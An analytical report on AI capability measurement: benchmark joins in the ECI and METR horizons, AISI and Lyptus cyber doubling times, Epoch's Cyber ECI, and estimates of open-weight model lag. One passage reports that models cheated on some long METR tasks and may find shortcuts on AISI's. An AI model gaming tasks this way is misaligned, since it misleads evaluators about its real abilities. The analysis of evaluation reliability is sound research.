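Gregory Lewis argues in *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* (2026) that the acceleration in both the ECI and METR's horizons could be an artefact of measurement. Both series join easier tests to harder ones, and Lewis thinks both joins may have made progress appear to speed up in 2024.

The ECI joins older benchmarks to newer ones. Many new benchmarks appeared from 2024 onwards, mostly in maths, coding and multi-step reasoning, where reasoning models are strongest. Lewis found that their slopes are about 1.5 times as steep as those of earlier benchmarks, or about twice as steep without a setting in the fit that pulls the slopes closer together. If the index gradually became more of a reasoning test, models that improved mainly at reasoning would appear to improve faster in general.

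A simple example shows how much a change in the mix of tests could accelerate the index. Suppose that reasoning and all other abilities each improve at a steady rate, with reasoning improving faster, and that the index is their weighted average. If reasoning's weight rose from half of the index to all of it, reasoning would have to improve 19 times as fast as the other abilities to produce a 90% acceleration. If its weight rose from a quarter to all, 2.7 times as fast would be enough. For a 30% acceleration, the bottom of Epoch's interval, reasoning would have to improve only 1.9 times as fast if it started at half. A change in the mix could plausibly explain a small acceleration, but it could explain the full 90% only if the mix changed drastically.

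METR joins the SWAA tasks, which take people seconds, to the longer HCAST tasks. An HCAST task is something like a chain of small actions that must all succeed. If a model's success rate on each action rises from 99% to 99.5%, the change barely shows in a test of single actions, but the chance of completing 100 in a row goes from 37% to 61%. HCAST should therefore separate models more sharply than SWAA does, and steady progress would look faster once models had mastered the short tasks.

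Lewis cites an odd feature of METR's results as support. Claude Opus 4.6 fails some short tasks, and changing those failures to successes *lowers* its time horizon by about 25%. METR's formula uses one slope per model, so failures on easy tasks make the curve shallower. Without them, the curve is steeper and reaches 50% at a shorter task length. One would expect this if the two collections needed different slopes.

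The timing in METR's older data also fits reasonably well. SWAA supplied 39% of the tasks. In the data Epoch AI used, the leading models' average score was 36% in March 2023, 40% that November and 48% in June 2024. If every task counts equally, the leading models passed the level of the join in late 2023 or the first half of 2024, which is close to the ECI's break but several months before METR's. The boundary is blurred because models solve some longer tasks while still failing short ones.

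Lewis thinks the other two measures also fit the theory. WeirdML is a single benchmark, so it has no such join, and its trend has no bend. The maths index has only one benchmark from before 2024, MATH Level 5. That benchmark's slope is 30–40% lower than the others', and the index's bend looks smaller than the ECI's. Lewis admits that the theory may be influencing this reading. Epoch's explanation also predicts a straight line for WeirdML, so that result doesn't favour either explanation.

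Lewis also objects more broadly that Epoch AI treats equal gains in ECI points as equally impressive and a change in slope as a change in the speed of progress. The size of an ECI point depends on the assumption that every benchmark's scores follow the same S-shaped curve. Without that assumption, ECI scores still rank the models, but the distances between them could be stretched or compressed, which could create or remove a bend. METR's chart also assumes an S-shaped curve, so adding it to the comparison does not test this assumption.

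### The case for a real change

The three accelerating measures may also agree because AI really did start to improve faster. Epoch AI describes several changes that came within a few months of each other. Developers let models use more computing power while answering, models began to write out their reasoning, and developers relied more on reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. This training is easiest when a program can check the answer, as in much of maths and programming. A real common cause like this would not make the measures' errors correlated.

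Comparing models released at about the same time helps test Lewis's explanation. If progress were steady and only the scale had a bend, reasoning and non-reasoning models of the same date should have similar scores. The Chinese company DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1, a reasoning model built from it, less than four weeks later. In Epoch AI's September data, R1 scores 139.7 and V3 133.1, and their 90% intervals do not overlap. That gap is about a year of progress at the rate for non-reasoning models. R1 also has a longer METR horizon than V3, 27 minutes compared with 18, but this evidence is weaker because the intervals are wide and overlap.

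The WeirdML data contain a similar jump. o1-preview had a horizon of 6.2 hours, more than three times that of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was released less than three months earlier. *WeirdML Time Horizons* gives intervals for the two that do not overlap. The next model in its list to set a record, o4-mini, came seven months later and reached only 8.4 hours. Reasoning models may have given WeirdML horizons a one-time boost that a straight line fitted to the whole period smooths out.

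These comparisons make it unlikely that the joins between tests explain all of the acceleration. They do not address Lewis's point about the mix of tests, since R1 would beat V3 by less on an index with fewer maths and coding problems. Epoch similarly warns that the three accelerating measures are concentrated in programming and maths, and that progress may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to check. The evidence is therefore fairly good for an acceleration on checkable tasks but weak for a general one.

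Refitting the ECI with the same benchmarks throughout would directly test the effect of the benchmark mix, but few benchmarks are easy enough for models from 2023 and hard enough for current ones. Epoch names this as the main limit on its analysis. METR's bend is easier to check, because anyone can drop the SWAA tasks from its public results and fit the trend from GPT-4 onwards. Repeating the acceleration tests with the Bayesian version of the ECI would also be useful, because its new way of estimating the benchmarks' slopes could affect the bend that Lewis questions. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* dates the switch to 4 November 2026, after all three analyses.

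### The ECI as a check on METR

Readers were using one series to check the other before Epoch's April report. *METR time horizons now 10x/year*, a LessWrong post about METR's January 2026 update, estimates that horizons now double about every 3.5 months, roughly twice the original pace. The post acknowledges that this could be an artefact of METR's tasks, which it describes as only coding. It uses the ECI as a "sanity check" and finds that progress there also became about twice as fast in early 2024. It argues that the current pace suggests a median of three years to artificial general intelligence.

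The check has some value because METR's results were probably not in the ECI at the time, so a fault confined to METR's tasks or human times would not have distorted the ECI. But the concern in the post was that developers concentrate on coding, and the ECI shares much of that problem because it also leans towards programming and maths. The close match in size also depends on which METR figures are used. The post compares METR's newest trend with its original seven-month doubling time, while Epoch looked for a break within the older METR data and found an acceleration of only 40%.

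## Cyber tests by the UK AI Security Institute and Epoch's cyber index

AISI tests models on its own cybersecurity tasks and has its own figures for how long people take to complete them, so its cyber results are a better check on METR's trend than any reanalysis of METR's results. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, which AISI published in May 2026, gives a doubling time of 4.7 months for AISI's cyber tasks and 4.2 months for METR's software tasks. AISI calculated both numbers, and the match between them depends partly on the period and success rate it chose.

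### Tasks, human times and a token limit

AISI bases the series on what it calls its narrow suite, a set of self-contained exercises in which a model must find and use a weakness in a test system. By July 2026 the suite had 96 tasks, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. AISI uses 70 of them for comparisons over time. Of these, 43 need at most about three years of professional experience and 8 need ten years or more.

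AISI timed experts on over a third of its tasks and uses experts' estimates of how long the rest take. Only six tasks take eight hours or more, the longest takes 12 hours, and AISI has few measured times for those six. METR's suite has the same weakness.

Estimates of how long an expert would need for long cyber tasks can be rough. AISI also runs two *cyber ranges*, simulated networks where a model must complete a long sequence of steps. In its paper on the ranges, AISI estimated that an expert would need 14 hours for the 32-step corporate network range, but in later posts it gave 20 hours. The ranges don't count towards the time horizons, but some estimates for the longest tasks in the narrow suite could be off by a similar amount.

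AISI fits the same kind of curve as METR but focuses on the 80% horizon, while METR's headline figures use the 50% horizon. AISI also limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. With that limit, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes.

The token limit keeps results comparable over time, but it makes the models look weaker than they are. On its cyber ranges, AISI allows up to 100 million tokens and expects models would do better with more. Recent models gain the most from a higher limit, so a fixed limit probably makes progress look slower too. A doubling time of 4.7 months means 3.6 doublings over the roughly 17 months from OpenAI's o1-preview to February 2026. If the limit hid one doubling for the newest models and none for the oldest, there would have been 4.6 doublings without it, or one every 3.7 months.

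METR also sets a token limit, but it checks whether each model had enough tokens. It chooses and adjusts the software around each model, while AISI uses one simple set-up. These differences make it less likely that the two series share an error, but they make the doubling times harder to compare.

### From eight months to 4.7

In November 2025, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated a doubling time of eight months, at both 50% and 80% success. AISI describes the later figure of 4.7 months as an acceleration, but the two estimates cover different periods. The eight-month trend in the *Frontier AI Trends Report* starts in early 2023, and the 4.7-month trend starts in late 2024, when reasoning models appeared.

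The estimated doubling time can depend heavily on the starting date. On METR's newer suite, it is about a third shorter for models since 2024 than for models since 2023. If AISI's series behaved the same way, moving the starting date would cut its doubling time from eight months to about 5.4, even if the pace did not change between November and February.

The human times may also have changed. The eight-month chart used only expert estimates, and AISI called its figure an upper bound. To separate the causes, AISI would have to fit both periods with the same tasks and human times.

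The estimated doubling time of 4.7 months does not depend heavily on any one model. When AISI left out each model in turn, the estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. This range is not a confidence interval, and it does not account for the choice of tasks or errors in the human times, which are the larger worry with so few long tasks.

Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted. Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks on every attempt. GPT-5.5 did the same on five of them, and on the sixth after AISI removed the token limit. AISI does not know whether these results are a single jump or the start of a faster trend.

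Six tasks are too few to measure horizons this long. A model that can solve 80% of such tasks would solve all six tasks in a random sample about a quarter of the time (0.8⁶ = 0.26), and even a model that can solve only 61% would do so about 5% of the time. AISI's error bars for both models therefore reach very high values. Removing the token limit for all tasks would make the problem worse, because success rates would be too high for AISI to calculate a horizon.

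Results also depend on which version of the model is tested. The April results in AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* are for an earlier checkpoint, a version of the model saved during development. That checkpoint completed the corporate network range in 3 of 10 attempts and never completed the other range. The newer checkpoint that AISI tested for its May post completed the corporate network range in 6 of 10 attempts and the other range in 3 of 10.

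In its July post, AISI gave success rates by difficulty level but no new doubling time, so it did not settle whether the faster pace had continued. It described the results of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 as among the largest jumps in cyber capability since its testing began. AISI is developing harder tests, including ranges with active defenders, which should help distinguish between the strongest models again.

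### How AISI got 4.2 months for METR

METR charts both 50% and 80% time horizons, but *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives doubling times only for the 50% horizons. AISI fitted its own trend to METR's 80% horizons for leading models from o1-preview onwards. It found a doubling time of 4.2 months without Mythos Preview and 4.0 months with it.

| Series | Success rate | Models since | Doubling time | Growth per year |
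| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AISI's cyber tasks, November 2025 | 50% and 80% | Early 2023 | 8 months | 2.8-fold |
| AISI's cyber tasks, February 2026 | 80% | Late 2024 | 4.7 months | 5.9-fold |
| METR's tasks, calculated by AISI | 80% | September 2024 | 4.2 months | 7.2-fold |
| METR's tasks, calculated by METR | 50% | 2019 | 6.4 months | 3.6-fold |
| METR's tasks, calculated by METR | 50% | 2023 | 4.3 months | 6.9-fold |
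| METR's tasks, calculated by METR | 50% | 2024 | 2.9 months | 17-fold |

AISI's comparison is sensible because it uses the same success rate and nearly the same starting date for both series. But the two series match closely only over this period. For models since 2023, AISI's doubling time is nearly twice METR's. AISI called its eight-month estimate an upper bound, so the two results are consistent, but they only weakly support each other.

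The success rate probably makes less difference than the starting date. If every model's curve had the same slope, the 50% and 80% horizons would grow at the same rate. The 50% horizon is usually four to six times as long as the 80% horizon. If that ratio had moved from one end of the range to the other over 17 months, an 80% doubling time of 4.2 months would correspond to a 50% doubling time between 3.7 and 4.9 months. METR describes the two trends as very similar, so the real difference is probably smaller.

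That leaves a large gap between METR's doubling time of 2.9 months since early 2024 and AISI's 4.2 months since o1-preview. The most likely reason is that METR's trend includes the jump in scores when reasoning models arrived, which makes it steeper, while AISI's starts with o1-preview and leaves the jump out. AISI also made its calculation after METR corrected a modelling mistake that had lengthened recent horizons, but that correction was at most 20%, too small to explain much of the gap.

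According to Metavert, METR's corrected doubling time since 2023 is about 129 days, with a 95% interval from 104 to 158. That is also 4.2 months. Readers could easily mistake this coincidence for confirmation of AISI's calculation, but METR's figure describes 50% horizons over a longer period.

The interval runs from 3.4 to 5.2 months, and a trend since late 2024 should be less certain because it is based on fewer models. METR's study of other domains had already found doubling times of two to six months in science, maths and programming. Any cyber result in that range would have looked like broad agreement, so a result within half a month of METR's is only slightly more impressive than one within two months. The two series also measure different skills, so their doubling times could differ even if both were exactly right.

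### What "independent data" covers

AISI concludes that the direction of change and the rapid growth were consistent across the models, methods and "independent data we examined". METR's results are the main outside data in the post, and they are independent in one important respect. METR wrote or commissioned its own tasks, paid its own people to do them and ran the models itself, so a mistake in AISI's human times could not have affected METR's horizons.

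METR's and AISI's test suites might still share some public hacking exercises, though this is unconfirmed. METR includes cybersecurity tasks, and some tasks in its HCAST collection have public solutions, while AISI has used public exercises in earlier tests. A modest overlap would make the two measures only slightly less independent. If 20 of AISI's 96 tasks were also among METR's 228 and all tasks counted equally, the shared tasks would produce a correlation of about 0.14 between the two series' errors (20 divided by the square root of 96 × 228).

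A more serious link is that AISI took its method from METR, including the straight-line assumption that Nguyen and Fithian found fails on METR's tasks between 2 and 30 minutes. Claude Sonnet 4.5's 80% horizon on AISI's tasks lies in that range, and those of weaker models probably do too. The 80% horizons of the earlier reasoning models METR tested also fall in or near this range, where a task's length in minutes is least informative, because 80% horizons are several times shorter than 50% horizons. Checking whether the assumption fails in the same way on AISI's tasks would require results for individual tasks.

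Both organisations run their tests on Inspect, but this probably matters little. They also test many of the same models. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* describes a chart that includes Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which METR has also tested. The overlap matters mainly if developers increasingly train models on exercises that a program can score, which would make both series grow faster than the models' ability in ordinary work.

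Cheating could also affect both METR's and AISI's results. Metavert reports that METR's reviewers judged at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours to be illegitimate. A model that looks for shortcuts in METR's tasks may do the same in AISI's, and this would matter most for the long tasks that the newest results depend on.

METR's data support AISI's stated conclusion that growth has been rapid and in the same direction. They give weaker support for the specific doubling time of four to five months, because AISI chose the period and success rate that bring the two figures closer. They give little support for the jump in spring 2026. Adding Mythos Preview to METR's series shortened the doubling time by only 0.2 months, though METR had tested an early version of the model and had no time horizon for GPT-5.5.

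### Cyber horizons from Lyptus Research

Lyptus Research, a small Australian nonprofit, has produced another set of cyber time horizons with its own experts. According to Clark (2026) in *Import AI 452*, the study used seven cyber benchmarks and 291 tasks, and ten security professionals calibrated the time estimates. Horizons at 50% success doubled every 9.8 months for models since 2019 and every 5.7 months for models since 2024. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 3.2 hours and GPT-5.3 Codex 3.1 hours, both above the trend.

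This supports AISI's finding, because two groups with different tasks and experts found that cyber horizons double roughly every five or six months. It also weakens the match with METR. At the same success rate and with the same starting year, METR's doubling time was 2.9 months, half as long as Lyptus's. That means horizons grew about 17-fold a year on METR's tasks and 4.3-fold on Lyptus's.

The token limit may explain part of the difference. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, Lyptus allowed two million tokens per attempt in its main results. With ten million, GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5. That is 1.8 doublings, or about ten months of progress at the rate Lyptus measured. Lyptus concluded that it was probably still underestimating the rate of progress. AISI's limit is almost the same,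 so both cyber series could underestimate the rate of progress for the same reason.

An earlier version of the study shows how much the results depend on the human times. According to *Extending cyber task horizons* (Peters, 2025), it found a 50% horizon of only six minutes for the best models of June 2025 and a doubling time of about five months. Peters had relied heavily on AI to help estimate the human times and had given each model one attempt per task. Some of the times came from hacking competitions and recorded the fastest team rather than a typical expert. In *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity*, Peters (2025) agreed that using the fastest teams' times could be a major reason why his horizons were so much shorter than METR's.

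The 3.2-hour horizon is 32 times the six-minute one, and the models behind the two figures were released about eight months apart. At a doubling time of 5.7 months, eight months of progress would account for only a 2.6-fold rise. Most of the rest probably comes from the new tasks, the new human times and the changed set-up. The doubling time changed much less, from about 5 months to 5.7, so these studies are a better guide to how fast AI is improving than to how long a task it can complete.

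Lyptus is not fully independent of METR. It used METR's method, and METR's Joel Becker paid for one of the two grants behind the work. On the Manifund funding page *3 months career transition into AI safety research software engineering*, Becker wrote that his colleagues were more excited about Peters's work than about that of anyone else outside METR who built directly on METR's work. The two grants put about $70,000 into the published cyber study, including about $10,000 for the experts. None of this suggests that Lyptus adjusted its results, and a doubling time twice as long as METR's would be unlikely if it had. But because the study used METR's method, it can't be used to check whether that method is sound.

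### Epoch's Cyber ECI

Epoch AI measures cyber capability without using how long tasks take humans. Its general index contains almost no cybersecurity benchmarks, so in June 2026 it published a separate Cyber ECI. Epoch's *Domain-specific ECI* explains the calculation. Epoch adds 34 cyber benchmarks to the general ones and fits them all together to estimate each benchmark's difficulty and slope. It then keeps those values fixed and recalculates each model's capability from its cyber scores alone.

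Epoch scales all its domain indices to rise at the same overall pace as the general ECI. The Cyber ECI can therefore show that one model is unusually far ahead, but not whether cyber capability as a whole doubles every five months or every ten. It provides evidence about the jump by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, but not about AISI's doubling time.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) fits a straight line to the scores since early 2025 and finds that the released version of Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of it, with a 90% interval from 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval from 1 to 5. AISI had also found both models above the trend.

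Some of this evidence is AISI's own. Epoch's appendix lists 15 groups of benchmarks, two of which are AISI's. The narrow suite enters as four benchmarks, one for each difficulty level, and the two cyber ranges as two more. Counting every part separately gives the full 34:

| Source of the tests or results | Benchmarks in the Cyber ECI |
| --- | --- |
| AISI's narrow suite | 4 |
| AISI's cyber ranges | 2 |
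| OpenAI's reports on its own models | 18 |
| Lyptus's test runs | 2 |
| Others, including Anthropic, Microsoft and public leaderboards | 8 |

Epoch AI took most of its scores for AISI's tests from AISI's published charts. It attributes much of Mythos Preview's lead to AISI's ranges, two newer tests based on real software flaws (ExploitBench and ExploitGym), and an Anthropic test based on financial contracts. Anyone who cites the Cyber ECI as confirmation of AISI's range results is therefore using those results twice.

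AISI's finding about time horizons is more independent of Epoch's index, because it comes from the narrow suite. AISI's April charts of that suite show the earlier checkpoint of Mythos Preview, so they probably contributed little or nothing directly to Epoch's score for the released version. For that version, Epoch used AISI's result on the corporate network range but had to leave out the other range, because AISI hadn't published an average. The two findings may therefore be linked only through that one result and AISI's influence on the estimated difficulty of the benchmarks.

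Because AISI's score is one of several, it would have to be extreme or very heavily weighted to produce most of the seven-month lead. Suppose, for illustration, that the released version had eight equally weighted scores, and that AISI's range implied a lead of 14 months while the other seven implied 6 months on average. The combined lead would be 7 months, and removing AISI's score would lower it to 6.

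The other sources also have weaknesses. Epoch took the results for 18 of the 34 benchmarks from OpenAI's reports. These results help to place OpenAI's models relative to each other but don't directly compare them with Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview's perfect score on the contract test came from Anthropic, which developed the model. Epoch also had to guess the highest achievable score on some benchmarks. For ExploitGym, it used 65%, based on an estimate by the benchmark's creators, and found that any value of 50% or more gave similar results.

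The Cyber ECI is therefore good evidence that Mythos Preview was ahead of the trend, and only a small part of that evidence appears to come from AISI. It is much weaker evidence on whether AISI has the size of the jump right. At AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months, a lead of seven months would make a model's horizon 2.8 times as long as the trend predicts, with a range of 1.6 to 6.8 times across Epoch's interval. AISI's tests can't narrow this range, because Mythos Preview solved all the longest tasks in the suite.

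Epoch AI publishes the processed results behind the Cyber ECI, so others could remove AISI's six benchmarks, refit the index and see how much of the lead remains. That lead would be a more independent check on AISI than the published seven months, though with fewer benchmarks its interval would probably be even wider. Anthropic's test would be worth removing in a separate run, because relying on a developer's own result is a different kind of weakness.

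## Estimates of how far open-weight models lag

AISI's cyber results describe the most capable models, but governments also want to know when anyone will be able to download a model with the same capabilities. An *open-weight* model has parameters that anyone can download and run, while a closed model is available only through its developer. The *open-weight lag* is the time between a closed model's release and the release of the first open-weight model that matches it. Developers can monitor closed models and ban people who misuse them, but nobody can recall a downloaded copy. AISI therefore treats the lag in cyber skills as the time defenders have to prepare.

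In December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute put the general lag at four to eight months. Neither number came from its own tests.

### Two datasets behind one range

The four-month estimate comes from the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, the testing company whose leaderboard Zhu used. The eight-month estimate comes from METR's time horizons on its original task suite, and AISI calls it an upper bound. One likely reason is that METR tests some models late or not at all, so an untested open model may have caught up sooner. The range therefore consists of two estimates from different test results and is not a margin of error around a single estimate.

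AISI used version 2.2 of the Intelligence Index, which combines eight benchmarks. AISI doesn't name them but says they cover maths, coding, multilingual ability and reasoning. Any that are also used in the ECI would make AISI's four-month estimate less independent of Epoch's estimates of the lag. If four of the eight were among 15 equally weighted ECI scores, the errors of the two indices would have a correlation of about 0.37 (4 divided by the square root of 8 × 15).

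Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) points out that the Intelligence Index changes its tests between versions. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) already uses version 4.1.1, so its comparisons of open and closed models don't continue AISI's.

AISI calls the models "open-source", although its own definition of the term also requires developers to release their code and training process. Most estimates of the lag are about open-weight models. Mozilla examined 16 notable open releases and found that none met the training data requirement in the usual definition of open source.

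### Counting the months

AISI measures the lag as the time from the release of a leading closed model to the release of the first open model that equals or exceeds its score. Epoch AI publishes the scores and dates needed to work through an example.

OpenAI released GPT-5, a closed model with an ECI of 150.00, on 7 August 2025. The Chinese company Moonshot released the open-weight Kimi K2.5 on 27 January 2026, but its score of 148.22 was below GPT-5's. Kimi K2.6 followed on 20 April 2026 and scored 151.60. By AISI's method, GPT-5's lead lasted 256 days, or 8.4 months.

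The answer changes if the search runs backwards from the open model, as in Raschka's method. The first closed model to score at least 151.60 was Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 153.45 on 18 November 2025, 153 days (5.0 months) before Kimi K2.6. Both calculations are correct and use the same scores. Searching forwards tends to lengthen the lag because the count continues until an open model comes out that may be well above the required score, while searching backwards tends to shorten it because the closed model may be well above the open one.

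AISI's method could also err in the other direction, by understating the lag. Some closed models had no open match by the third quarter of 2025, and AISI marks them separately on its charts. An average over matched pairs would leave out these models, which may turn out to have the longest lags.

Epoch uses a looser definition of catching up. It refits the ECI many times on random resamples of the benchmark scores and counts an open model as caught up if it scores higher than the closed model in at least 5% of the refits. Kimi K2.5, less than 2 points behind GPT-5, might well meet that threshold, which would cut the lag in the example from 8.4 months to 5.7. Epoch applied the rule to every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026 and found an average lag of four months. Requiring a strictly higher score raised the average to six months.

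Under Epoch's rule, noisier scores make the lag look shorter because a weaker model more often outscores a stronger one by chance. The six-month figure also fits Epoch's other results better. Open models trailed by 8 ECI points on average, and at the frontier's recent pace of 14 to 15.5 points a year, closed models take six to seven months to gain that much.

An earlier Epoch AI analysis, covering January 2023 to October 2025, found an average lag of three months and a gap of about 7 points. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also used the ECI, but said only that the lag was less than a year. That is compatible with AISI's range and nearly every other published estimate, so the agreement does little to confirm any of them.

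### Why METR's tasks gave a longer lag

AISI offers two hypotheses for the difference between its numbers. Developers behind the frontier may tune their models more heavily to popular benchmarks, like those in the Intelligence Index, or open models may have particular trouble with long tasks, which METR's suite contains and ordinary question-and-answer tests do not. Using different inputs was useful because the disagreement drew attention to weaknesses that a single index could have hidden.

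Later results support both hypotheses. *How far behind are open models?* compares nine public benchmarks with eight private ones, using about 110 results. Open models trail by roughly four to six months on the public benchmarks and eight to ten on the private ones. Developers tuning open models to public tests could explain this difference, but the private benchmarks might also be harder or involve longer tasks.

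AISI's own cyber tests are better suited to examining task length. In July 2026, AISI compared the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 with earlier closed models. On AISI's narrow tasks, GLM-5.2 performed like Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On the 32-step corporate network range, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months before GLM-5.2. DeepSeek V4 Pro also did relatively worse on the range. Both models fall further behind on AISI's longer tasks, which tuning to public benchmarks can't easily explain.

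AISI treats the ranges as weaker evidence because it has few of them. A model that stalls partway may also lack the skill for one step, rather than the ability to keep working for a long time.

### CAISI's own tests

In May 2026, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found in its own tests that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier and performed similarly to GPT-5. In DeepSeek's own benchmark results, the model matched Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then only about two months old.

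CAISI chose its benchmarks before seeing the results, and two of them were private. On those two, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 46% against Opus 4.6's 63% on ARC-AGI-2's visual puzzles, and 44% against 60% on PortBench, which involves rewriting programs in another language. The gap was only 5 points on SWE-Bench Verified, a public software test, and the DeepSeek model was slightly ahead on three public maths contests. The ARC-AGI-2 puzzles are private but are not long projects, so the large gap on them suggests that task length does not fully explain the difference between AISI's numbers.

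CAISI's method resembles Epoch's. Both use item response theory, but CAISI fits a simpler formula to individual tasks:

$$p_{ij} = \sigma(\theta_i - \delta_j)$$

Here θᵢ is the capability of model *i*, δⱼ is the difficulty of task *j*, and *p* is the probability that the model solves the task. The function σ is the same S-shaped curve as in Epoch's formula. Unlike Epoch, CAISI uses no slopes, and it gives each subject area equal weight.

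CAISI then converts the capabilities to a scale on which every 400 extra points multiply a model's odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and Opus 4.6 scored 999, so Opus 4.6 has about 3.1 times the odds of solving a given task. If DeepSeek V4 Pro has an even chance of solving a task, Opus 4.6 should succeed about 76% of the time and GPT-5.5, which scored 1260, about 93%.

CAISI runs the tests itself, so mistakes in the scores that Epoch collects from leaderboards and developers can't affect CAISI's estimate. The two still share part of their statistical method and some benchmarks, including a mock version of the AIME maths contest. CAISI also compares US with Chinese models rather than closed with open ones. This makes little difference for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which is Chinese and open-weight, because the leading US models are closed.

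CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found a shorter lag in July, when GLM-5.2 performed similarly overall to GPT-5.2, which was six months older. This does not necessarily mean that the gap had narrowed, because CAISI's tests no longer included ARC-AGI-2, which measures abstract reasoning. In May, abstract reasoning had counted for a fifth of the overall result, and DeepSeek V4 Pro was particularly weak in that area.

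The table below shows, for each of these two open models, how the estimated lag in months varies with the source of the scores. Some lags are calculated from the release dates of the models that the sources name. The Artificial Analysis row comes from *How far behind is open-source AI?*, an interactive chart of its Intelligence Index.

| Source of the scores | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GLM-5.2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
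| The model's developer | About 2 | At most 2 (coding only) |
| Artificial Analysis | 2.2 | 3.4 |
| AISI, narrow cyber tasks | 5 | 4 |
| CAISI, cyber tests | – | 4 |
| AISI, corporate network range | At least 7 | Just under 7 |
| CAISI, all subjects | 8 | 6 |

Estimates of the lag for the same model differ by a factor of up to about four. Both developers' figures are at the low end, a good reason to check who ran the tests before comparing lags. Some of the variation is real, because a model can be further behind in one subject than another.

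CAISI and AISI both found that GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on cyber tasks. AISI used its narrow suite, while CAISI used a benchmark of recent flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine and a collection of hacking challenges. CAISI ran at least some of its tests on AISI's Inspect software, but their agreement is still much stronger evidence than if one had simply repeated the other's result.

### The latest estimates

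The most recent general estimate is Raschka's, from 3 December 2026. He used the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts old and new models on a common scale. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open models with a score of 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 64 days before Moonshot released Kimi's weights on 4 November.

By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days, because a model's lag increases by a day every day after its release until a better open model appears. Raschka's two-month and three-month figures are therefore both right, but only the three-month figure describes how far behind the best open model was in December. The best US open model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

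Lags at release also vary widely. On data from Artificial Analysis, DeepSeek V3 was 9.8 months behind in December 2024, the widest gap in *How far behind is open-source AI?* Less than four weeks later, DeepSeek released R1, which Raschka puts 130 days (4.3 months) behind. The two calculations use different indices, but most of the drop probably reflects DeepSeek's move to reasoning models. The lag therefore shrinks quickly in a trend that starts with V3 but changes little in one that starts with R1.

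The date of an open release can be ambiguous too. Moonshot made Kimi K3 available on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. Raschka uses the release date of the weights and gets a lag of 95 days. Using the earlier date would shorten the lag by up to 11 days, assuming Moonshot kept to its plan.

For cyber skills, Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, used Epoch's Cyber ECI. GLM-5.3, GLM-5.2's successor, scored where the closed frontier had been six to seven months earlier. Epoch AI reported this result in October 2026. These are the main estimates from 2026, with the test results each one uses:

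| Publisher | Period or date | Lag | Source of the test results |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Epoch AI | January–May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 by a stricter rule | ECI, which combines Epoch's tests, leaderboards and developers' reports |
| CAISI | July 2026 | 6 months overall, 4 for cyber | CAISI |
| AISI | July 2026 | 4–7 months for cyber | AISI |
| Mozilla | September 2026 | 4.4 months | METR |
| Barry | October 2026 | 6–7 months for cyber | Cyber ECI |
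| Raschka | December 2026 | 2 months at release, 3 by 3 December | Artificial Analysis |

The three cyber estimates are not independent of one another. In June, six of the 34 benchmarks in the Cyber ECI came from AISI, so Barry's result may partly reflect AISI's tests. Barry's result also concerns a newer open model than the AISI and CAISI estimates.

AISI reported that open models' cyber lag had narrowed from the 6–10 months seen for most of 2025, but warned that they might not repeat the jump made by Claude Mythos Preview. By late September, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) had reported that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, could build complete cyberattacks on its own, about five months after Anthropic announced its model. The researchers wrote the paper for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, and the fact that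 both models can build such attacks does not prove that they are equally good at it.

### One dataset under several names

AISI labels its borrowed figures clearly. The summary of its December 2025 report attributes the four-to-eight-month range to "external data", and the section on open models names Artificial Analysis and METR. The chart captions give the version of the index and the METR task collections. One caption is less clear because it says AISI "measured performance" on the eight benchmarks, which could suggest that AISI ran the tests.

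People who quote the figure can easily leave out its labels. A policy briefing might cite Artificial Analysis's scores as evidence that open models are about four months behind, then add that the UK government reached the same conclusion. Readers could take this as official confirmation of a company's result, although both claims come from the same test results. AISI calculated its lag from the original scores, so any errors in them carry over.

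The same problem affects METR's data. Mozilla fitted trends to METR's results and got a lag of 4.4 months, which it printed beside Epoch's estimate of four months. AISI had got eight months from earlier METR data. By the time of Mozilla's estimate, METR had tested newer models, and a fitted trend can be used to estimate the lag before a particular open model matches a particular closed one. Both estimates also rely on METR's data, so the difference between them doesn't show that two independent measurements disagree.

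If Mozilla's trends are right, the lag cannot have stayed at 4.4 months. Mozilla gives a doubling time of 3.9 months for open models and 5.5 months for closed ones. At those rates, open models would catch up in about 11 months, so the 4.4 months must describe a particular moment or an average. Mozilla also gives a ratio of 1.74 between their time horizons, but this adds no evidence of its own because it is just 4.4 months of growth at the closed models' rate (2 to the power of 4.4/5.5).

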